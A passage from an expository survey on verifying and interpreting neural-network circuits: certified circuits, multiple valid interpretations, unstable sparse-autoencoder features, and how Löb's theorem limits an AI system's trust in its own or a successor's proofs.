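| Taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

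The sampling method took less than half a second per circuit, but most of its circuits failed verification. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. The sampling method compared outputs only on the three original images. A method that also tested altered images would have been a fairer baseline, and probably a stronger one.

For the classifiers, the certificate covers only the correct label's score, which may differ between circuit and network by up to 2 points, or up to 5 for traffic signs. A circuit can meet that requirement and still choose a different label. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the correct label to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. On the digit network, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

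Covering a larger region also makes the circuits less informative. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. In the patching experiments, certified circuits for the photograph classifier kept 65.6 of its 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes each to find. A circuit that keeps most of the network is faithful, but we learn little from it about which parts of the network matter.

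### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuit discovery also depends on which examples the researcher picks. Swapping a few photographs of crocodiles for others can produce a different "crocodile circuit". *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In the paper's usual setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of a subset. The program includes a component in the final circuit if its estimated chance of selection is reliably above 95%, and rejects it if that chance is reliably below 5%. Otherwise it abstains, which also keeps the component out of the circuit.

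The certificate limits the effect of editing the examples. Suppose somebody adds, deletes or replaces one photograph. The random deletions remove the affected photograph 60% of the time, and the edit then makes no difference. It can therefore change a component's chance of selection by at most 40 percentage points. A chance above 95% stays above 55%, so most subsets would still select the component. With deletion probability p and threshold τ, the same argument covers r edits as long as

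τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5.

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows only one edit. With larger sets of examples, the program can delete a higher proportion of them, and Anani and colleagues report certificates for up to 59 edits.

The argument proves that an edit to the examples can't turn a certified inclusion into a certified rejection. The theorem makes a stronger claim, that the decision about each certified component stays exactly the same, and this doesn't follow. Suppose a discovery method always selects a certain neuron unless one odd photograph is among the examples. Without that photograph, the neuron's chance of selection is 100%. Adding it lowers the chance to 60%, so the program would abstain and the neuron would drop out of the circuit.

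On the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits recognised 95% of the images of their own class while keeping 34% of the components. Circuits found by the ordinary method recognised 83% and kept 70% of the components. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits recognised 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary ones. On GPT-2 small, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy on three language tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once.

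But the image results are also evidence that these circuits don't reproduce the full network's behaviour. The full network correctly classified only 78% of the ordinary images and 7% of the difficult ones. The test for each circuit used only images of that circuit's class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

A discovery method can select circuits stably without those circuits being faithful to the network. For example, a method that always returned the same ten neurons would get the best possible stability certificate, whatever those neurons did. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified do match the network near three chosen images, but three other images of the same class might lead to a different circuit.

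### How hard it is to find small circuits

Each test in a certified search is an NP-hard verification problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that the search is hard even when every test is easy. The result concerns *sufficient circuits*, sets of neurons that reproduce the network's output when all other neurons are set to zero. Testing a circuit on one given input means running it once, but deciding whether any sufficient circuit for that input has at most k neurons is NP-complete.

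If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that includes NP and that most complexity theorists believe is larger. The question is then whether there is a circuit whose outputs agree with the network's for all inputs, so even checking a proposed circuit requires a proof about all inputs. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty.

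Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy, however. The full network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so removing the components one by one, in any order, must break the behaviour at some point. A program can find a component where this happens by removing the first half and testing the rest, then removing more if the behaviour survives and fewer if it doesn't. With 100,000 components, this takes about 17 tests. The circuit left just before that component is removed can't lose it, but many of its other components may be superfluous.

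Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains some disappointing results in practice. Popular methods that remove one component at a time run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can look right on the test inputs but contain unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs. The explanation is plausible, though it again relies on worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

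### Universal claims over bounded domains

Proving something useful about a known circuit may matter more than finding the smallest one. Suppose engineers trace a fault to one part of a language model and modify that part. They want to know that the fault can't recur and that the change hasn't broken anything else. Tests can support either claim only for the inputs they cover. A proof about every possible prompt is out of reach, but it might be possible to prove a narrower claim, such as "on this set of inputs, this subcircuit cannot activate that feature".

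The main argument for joining interpretability to formal methods is that interpretability identifies the part worth making a claim about, and the verifier can then prove that something can't happen in a given domain, not just that it hasn't been observed. In the maximum network, the first neuron can serve as a feature for "the first number is larger". If x1 is at most 0.4 and x2 is at least 0.6, then x1 − x2 is at most −0.2, so the feature can't be active. The proof takes one subtraction because the circuit is tiny and the domain is precise.

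Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried this on language tasks. A transformer with about 8,000 parameters learned to choose the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches the opening one. Somani verified a circuit of three connections for quotation marks and one of six for brackets. Each circuit gave the same answers as a simple symbolic program, each of its connections was needed for at least one input, and irrelevant changes to the text did not affect its output. Each task has only 128 inputs, so running them all would establish the match with the program just as well. The solver was more useful for proving that no small change to the circuit's final internal vector alters the decision, since there are infinitely many such changes.

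For a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani had to rebuild the network. He replaced softmax and the activation function with versions that are easier to verify, removed the normalisation layers, and substituted short programs for selected parts of the attention mechanism. The changes other than the programs raised the model's prediction error by about 2%. The resulting three-connection circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and all the checks together took 67 seconds. The solver also found a prompt outside the list that makes the circuit fail. For brackets, which need essentially the same algorithm, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact.

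After Somani installed the symbolic programs in the small model, ordinary retraining restored its accuracy by bypassing them. A proof about the programs would then have been correct but irrelevant to the model's behaviour. For the larger model he froze all the other parameters, which prevents retraining from creating a new bypass but doesn't remove one that already exists.

Zhang and colleagues studied two attention heads in the first layer of the original GPT-2 small, which earlier researchers had identified as attending to the previous occurrence of a repeated name. They proved that one head keeps its main target on all 60 test prompts when each coordinate of the input vectors is perturbed by up to 0.0005. They proved the same for the other head on only one prompt, although on 24 of the prompts that head did not attend to the expected word even before any perturbation. These proofs cover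 every perturbation within that limit and apply to parts of an unmodified language model, but the perturbations are too small to change a single word.

Small changes to the input can also alter an interpretation in larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate a language model's layers using features that people can interpret. In five families of open models, with up to about 2 billion parameters, input changes that barely affected meaning switched which features were dominant. They also computed a proven upper limit on how far a replacement can depart from the original, and tightened it by training the replacement with verification in mind.

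Formal methods have therefore produced the kind of claim the argument requires, but only for small networks, rebuilt models or very small neighbourhoods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also attributes the small scale of Hadad and colleagues' work to the difficulty of verifying modern transformers. It adds that a certified circuit isn't necessarily the network's only true circuit. In the toy XOR network, {v1} and {v2, v4} are both provably faithful, although they share no components.

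## How far circuits and features determine what a network represents

A certified circuit may not be the only one in its network, so a certificate can't establish that the circuit is *the* mechanism behind a behaviour. Assigning meanings to the circuit's parts makes the problem harder. Suppose the maximum network receives today's temperature as x1 and yesterday's as x2, and someone says the network finds the higher temperature by using its first neuron to detect warming. That explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

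- *A circuit reproduces the behaviour.* The evidence is a comparison of the circuit's outputs with the network's, either on examples or, with a verifier, over a whole region.
- *An algorithm describes the circuit.* "Take x2 and add the amount by which x1 exceeds it" is one of many ways to compute a maximum, so matching outputs are not enough. Researchers have to change values inside the network and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
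- *A feature means something about the world.* Here the claim is that the first neuron's activity means "today is warmer than yesterday". Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three criteria for this. The neuron must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the neuron must be able to get the property wrong. It could do so if today's thermometer were stuck at a high reading.

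### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers often write of "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough for a program to list nearly every candidate explanation. The networks had two input bits and two hidden layers, and they learned logic gates such as XOR.

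One search first looked for circuits by listing the possible subsets of neurons and connections and keeping those that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. It then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by finding a cutoff that separates activations counted as 1 from those counted as 0.

The other search began with algorithms, each written as a logical formula for XOR, and looked for neurons that might hold the formula's intermediate steps. It tested each placement of those steps with *interchange interventions*. The program runs the network on one input and records the chosen neurons' activations, then runs it on a second input with those neurons held at the recorded values. Making the same swap in the formula predicts what the network should output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this prediction is right, and Méloux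 and colleagues accepted only placements that scored 100%.

For one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, the search that began with circuits found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid readings each and 45,543 in total. The search that began with algorithms tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, some for each.

These numbers rise quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only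 its last few layers, which have ten neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

### Two readings of the same neurons

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens:

y = 3 ReLU(2 − a − b) − 2 ReLU(3 − 2a − 2b).

It computes XOR for bits a and b:

| Input bits | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
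| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron takes three values but a logic gate outputs only two, so to read a neuron as a gate we must choose a threshold above which it counts as 1. With thresholds of 0.5 for the first neuron and 2 for the second, the first is NAND, which is 1 unless both bits are 1, and the second is NOR, which is 1 only if both bits are 0. The output is then "first and not second". With thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5, the first is NOR, the second is NAND, and the output is "second and not first". Both readings give the correct output on all four inputs.

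The same ambiguity appears in a trained network. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit. One of its neurons computes NAND in half of them, with a threshold near 0, and NOR in the other half, with a threshold of 0.321.

In the two-neuron example, interchange interventions can distinguish the two readings. If we run the network on (0, 0) but force the first neuron to 1, its value on (0, 1), the output is 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as 0 with a threshold of 0.5. The reading with NAND first predicts this, because NAND and NOR are both 1. The other reading predicts 1, because under it the first neuron's NOR is now 0 and the second neuron's NAND is still 1. The reading with NAND first correctly predicts the result of every possible swap.

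The figure of 45,543 therefore probably overstates the problem. The search behind it compared readings with the network only on ordinary inputs, and some of the 24 listed readings differ only for combinations of values that no input produces. Swaps would probably eliminate many of these readings.

The 159 placements had already passed the interchange test, though some differ only in notation. In the appendix's example network, four formulas passed, and two of them use the same neurons for the same steps with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. But in both of those formulas, either of two neurons can hold the step "a or b", which is a real ambiguity.

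### When the mapping does the computing

In most trained networks, information about each step of an algorithm is spread over a whole layer rather than confined to one group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap values in those coordinates and then convert back. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. The expected algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. The network's layers fitted this algorithm only after a rotation of the activations.

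A causal abstraction is a mapping under which interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. The definition doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear, and this freedom can make a match meaningless. Suppose a hidden layer only copies three input bits, a, b and c, and later layers output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who suspects that the hidden layer has already computed a XOR b chooses a map that replaces the coordinate a with a XOR b and leaves b and c alone. This map is reversible, because XORing the new coordinate with b gives back a.

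Suppose we take the value of a XOR b from the input (1, 1, 0), which is 0, and insert it while the network runs on (1, 0, 0). Converting back turns the hidden layer into (0, 0, 0), so the network outputs 0. The suspected algorithm, "compute a XOR b, then XOR the result with c", also gives 0, and it matches the network's output on every other swap. But another map gives equally perfect support to the claim that the layer has computed b XOR c. The layer has computed neither value; the maps compute them instead.

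Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order, that no layer loses information about the input, and that each output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations. Because every layer retains all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can compute any intermediate value from it and then set the activations so that the later layers give the predicted answer.

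The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, a non-linear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. On the trained network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held each comparison. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

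They also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

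The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. In the task with pairs, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object.

A high interchange score is therefore evidence that a network implements an algorithm only together with an assumption about how the network encodes information. Scores from linear maps followed the language model's own progress more closely, which makes the linear assumption attractive, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may supply part of the solution.

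Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that had been found to encode a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Banning non-linear maps would therefore exclude some genuine mechanisms along with the spurious ones.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in a network each step of the algorithm is carried out. Showing that also requires assigning particular parts of the network to particular steps.

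### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to trained networks. An early theory of computation held that a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its states to the program's states makes the two sequences of states match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes the idea of running a program trivial. Searle's best-known example is a wall that, under a suitable mapping, runs a word processor.

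Suppose a rock warms from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees over four seconds, and a program alternates between "on" and "off". If we label 20.1 and 20.3 "on" and the other two temperatures "off", the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the program. With different labels, the rock would match any other sequence of four states.

The usual reply is that a program also determines what *would* happen in other circumstances. If a program has a reset button, a system running it must be one in which pressing the button would have changed what came next. Labeling the rock's states doesn't make this true of the rock. David Chalmers developed this reply in the 1990s, requiring that the system divide into parts that correspond to parts of the program's state, with matching causal relations between them. Interchange interventions test much the same requirement experimentally.

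Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this reply is incomplete. Their maps pass causal tests that the labels on the rock would fail, but can still align a network with almost any algorithm, so the choice of map must also be limited. Geiger and colleagues include such a limit by defining what a system computes relative to a class of permitted maps. They leave the class open and argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, especially whether it predicts new cases.

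This standard is sensible, and it rules out both examples. The labels on the rock predict nothing for 20.5 degrees, because somebody chose each label after seeing the temperature. The non-linear maps for language models failed on new names. If someone fixes a mapping in advance and it then predicts the effects of interventions on unfamiliar inputs, it is much harder to dismiss as that person's invention.

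### Whether learned features are reproducible

For large language models, researchers seldom start from a complete algorithm. They look for features, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z1d1 + z2d2 + ... + zmdm,

where most of the coefficients z are zero. Each direction d is a candidate feature. If the features belong to the model, and aren't products of the method, then two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones.

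Circuits and features often don't determine what a network represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. Only 30% of the features had a close match in the other run on Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, compared with 42% on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and a dictionary of about 33,000. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched features still had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that people would find meaningful.

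Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than in the earlier study, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

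Removing some of the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. More training reduced their number, but their share levelled off at about 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of this instability to the choice of axes. We can describe any position on a map by its distances east and north, or by its distances along axes turned by 45 degrees. Two people who choose these different axes share no directions, although they describe the same plane. Similarly, the individual directions of unstable features rarely reappear, but the space those directions span does.

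Artificial data with known features supports this explanation. When 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane, the autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The reproducible unit in a real network may therefore sometimes be a plane or a larger space with no privileged directions.

The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. On the same GPT-2 layer, less than 1% of features were unstable with the original type, which uses ReLU, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. All 96 main runs used the same data in the same order, so they test sensitivity to starting weights but not to the choice of data.

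### Features in random networks

We should be suspicious of a method that finds meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They scored the features with the standard automatic method, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters.

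Autoencoders trained on a random network can score well because the network still responds consistently to each word. The autoencoder can therefore find features for single words, which are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, scores fell to near chance. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of words than those of the random copies, which remained tied to one or a few, but the usual score doesn't measure this difference.

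Stability across runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than the scores of automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each type accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that misses most of the true features.

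Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The scores were nearly the same:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept in one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
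| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These restricted autoencoders are less random than they sound. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. With directions completely fixed at random, one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary version. The experiment is strong evidence that the standard tests are too easy, but much weaker evidence that the learned features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests.

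This question was still open in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across random initializations as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders and "interpretation vs. truth" as an open problem for the field.

### Whether there has to be one correct reading

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If every acceptable reading of a network predicts the same result for every intervention that anyone cares about, people can use whichever reading is most convenient. This works well for the compact proofs described earlier, because a rival interpretation can't invalidate a proved theorem.

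It works less well when readings agree on ordinary inputs but disagree about interventions, as the two readings of the XOR neurons do. An engineer who wanted to switch off NOR would change a different neuron under each reading. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

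Showing that a network doesn't represent something is even harder than showing that it does, because researchers would have to exclude readings that nobody has tried, whereas one good reading may be enough to support a positive claim. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have behaviours that no efficient procedure can find from their weights.

Another response is to compare whole classes of interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how they work.

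Their algorithm makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the network's own variants should be more similar about half the time, and the score is near 1. If its own variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

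Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task of naming the recipient of a gift, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

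This could let researchers interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one, but they need to know the circuit before they can make variants. The similarity measure also considers only linear relations between activations, so it relies on the kind of assumption Sutter and colleagues questioned.

Neither response explains what a feature is *about*. The maximum network could compare two auction bids instead of two temperatures. Its weights would be identical, but its first neuron would then mean "the first bid is higher". Many philosophers therefore look beyond the system's internal structure. On causal theories, a state's content depends on what normally causes it and what it then causes. On historical theories, it depends on what evolution or learning shaped the state to respond to.

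A network's training history may also help explain how a feature can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that judges correctly whether two objects are the same, except for one mismatched pair that it treats as a match. A complicated algorithm with this exception built in describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, as seems natural, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. A record of training could justify that preference, for example by showing that training penalised this answer.

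Such evidence lies outside the network, so a proof about the weights can't replace it. A verifier can prove that the first neuron of the maximum network is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2, but it can't prove that x1 is today's temperature, because that depends on how someone connected the thermometer. This is another example of the specification gap.

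## When a reasoning system must trust its own proofs

A proof that the maximum network's output stays below a limit involves no self-reference. Even if an AI system runs the verifier on a copy of its own weights, the theorem is still an ordinary statement about arithmetic and contains nothing about what the system can prove.

Self-reference arises when a statement concerns the proofs of the same formal system in which someone is trying to prove it. This happens in three situations:

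- *A system vouches for all its own conclusions*, by trying to prove that whatever it proves is true.
- *A system approves a successor* that will reason in the same formal system and act on what it proves.
- *A system's behaviour depends on proofs about that behaviour.* For example, a program might act only if it finds a proof that acting will achieve its goal.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

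Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for whole numbers. Its axioms describe counting, addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and a simple code turns any such string into a number, so some sentences of arithmetic are in effect about proofs. Let S be PA or a stronger system, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in S".

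S is *consistent* if it has no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence Con(S) expresses this as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that if S is consistent, S doesn't prove Con(S), though a stronger system may. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a proof of Con(S) within S wouldn't show that S is consistent.

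The reflection principle for S is that whatever S proves is true. For a single sentence A, it becomes Prov(A) → A, which means "if S proves A, then A". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that S can prove Prov(A) → A only if S can prove A.

The argument uses three facts about S:

- (a) If S proves A, then S also proves Prov(A), because S can carry out the check of that proof.
- (b) S proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
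- (c) S proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), which is fact (a) stated inside S.

It also uses Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences to construct a sentence L that S proves equivalent to Prov(L) → A. L therefore amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then A". Now suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A.

1. S proves L → (Prov(L) → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By (a), S proves that this implication is provable. Applying (b) twice, S proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)).
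3. By (c), S proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). Together with step 2, this gives Prov(L) → Prov(A).
4. By assumption, S proves Prov(A) → A, so S proves Prov(L) → A.
5. That is the other side of the equivalence, so S proves L.
6. By (a), S proves Prov(L).
7. From steps 4 and 6, S proves A.

Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, Con(S) is equivalent to "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If S proved Con(S), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, making it inconsistent.

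Löb's theorem can also help programs whose behaviour depends on proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, mentions earlier work in which agents that obey Löb's theorem cooperate. Suppose each of two programs cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in S that the other will cooperate. Let A be "both cooperate". If S proves A, both programs will eventually find the proofs they need, so both will cooperate. S can prove this implication, which is Prov(A) → A. By Löb's theorem, S then proves A, so the programs cooperate, given unlimited time to search.

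### An assistant's report

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that reasons in the formal system S and may take a certain action only after proving a sentence A, such as "the new controller keeps the car on the road". To save time, M builds an assistant, M′, that also searches for proofs in S. M′ then reports that it has proved A.

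M has a complete and correct description of M′, so it can conclude Prov(A), but its rule requires A itself. To get from one to the other, M needs Prov(A) → A. By Löb's theorem, M can prove this only if it can already prove A without the report. M therefore can't act on the report, even though M′ is working correctly.

The problem can arise without an assistant. M might have a short proof that some procedure would generate a proof of A, but that proof would be too long for any computer to write out. M would then have proved that A is provable in S without being able to conclude A.

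One remedy is to change M's rule so that Prov(A) permits the same action as A. M still can't prove that S is reliable, but its designers have made that judgement for it. Weaver shows that this isn't always enough. Suppose M proves "A or Prov(A)". If S is reliable, A is true in both cases, but M may be unable to prove either A or Prov(A) on its own, and the new rule doesn't cover the "or" statement.

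M also can't just delete "S proves" wherever the phrase occurs. PA proves the sentence "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", which is a version of Gödel's theorem. Deleting "PA proves" leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

### Checking the proof itself

A simpler solution works if M′ can send M the proof. M checks it line by line and so derives A itself, without assuming anything about M′ or about S as a whole.

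Logicians call the underlying principle *explicit reflection*. For any particular number p, S proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". There are two cases:

- If p does code a proof of A, then S proves A, and the implication follows.
- If p doesn't, a finite calculation in S shows this, and an implication whose condition is false is true.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) traces the principle to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938. For each particular number p, S can prove "if p codes a proof of A, then A". But S can't in general prove the single sentence "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A", because that is another way of writing Prov(A) → A.

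Löb's theorem therefore blocks only trust in proofs that M hasn't seen. Some network verifiers already produce certificates that can be checked by inspecting them. The regress of verifiers described earlier is a separate problem, because it concerns programming errors, while Löb's theorem would apply even if every program had no errors.

Inspection fails when a proof is too long to check. It also can't help M decide today whether to rely on proofs that M′ will find next year.

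### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this harder problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to a property that repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles across a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action will achieve a goal G. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule and also uses S.

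To approve building the successor, the agent must prove that doing so will lead to G. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves G. To conclude that the action does achieve G, it needs the reflection principle for every action the successor might take. Löb's theorem rules this out in general, and the agent has no proofs to inspect because the successor hasn't found them yet. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Unlike the limit set by Rice's theorem, it can arise with just one successor whose code the agent fully understands.

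Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent stays in charge and checks each proof it receives. For a system that rewrites its own code, this could mean protecting the part that controls actions from changes. The gatekeeper proposal described earlier has a similar structure. The drawback is that the original agent or gatekeeper never hands over control, and every proof must be short enough to check.

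Another response uses a hierarchy of systems. Let S1 be S together with the reflection principle for S, let S2 be S1 together with the reflection principle for S1, and so on. An agent that reasons in S5 can approve a successor that reasons in S4, which can approve one that reasons in S3. After five generations the successor reasons in S, and it can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Starting at a higher level allows more generations, but the number is still finite. Combining all the levels into one system doesn't help either, because Löb's theorem applies to the combined system too.

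This descent may limit the agent very little when the successor has a narrow job. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula, so it has infinitely many axioms, and it can prove the reflection principle for any finite set of them. An agent that uses PA can therefore rely on unseen proofs from an assistant that uses only a fixed finite set of those axioms. The certificate checker in Imandra is a practical example. The proof that it never accepts a bad leaf covers certificates that nobody has produced yet. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because Imandra's logic is much stronger than the simple arithmetic in a certificate.

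The obstacle is serious for an unlimited series of successors that must all reason at least as powerfully as the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct such a series whose reasoning power never falls below a chosen level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

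The derivation of Löb's theorem needs every one of its ingredients, so a logic that lacks one might avoid the theorem. Ahrenbach applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, includes the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. It also implies that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, which plays the role of fact (c). If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent then "knows" every sentence, including false ones. A standard logic of belief fails in a similar way because it requires beliefs to be consistent. Ahrenbach presents two alternative logics that avoid Löb's theorem.

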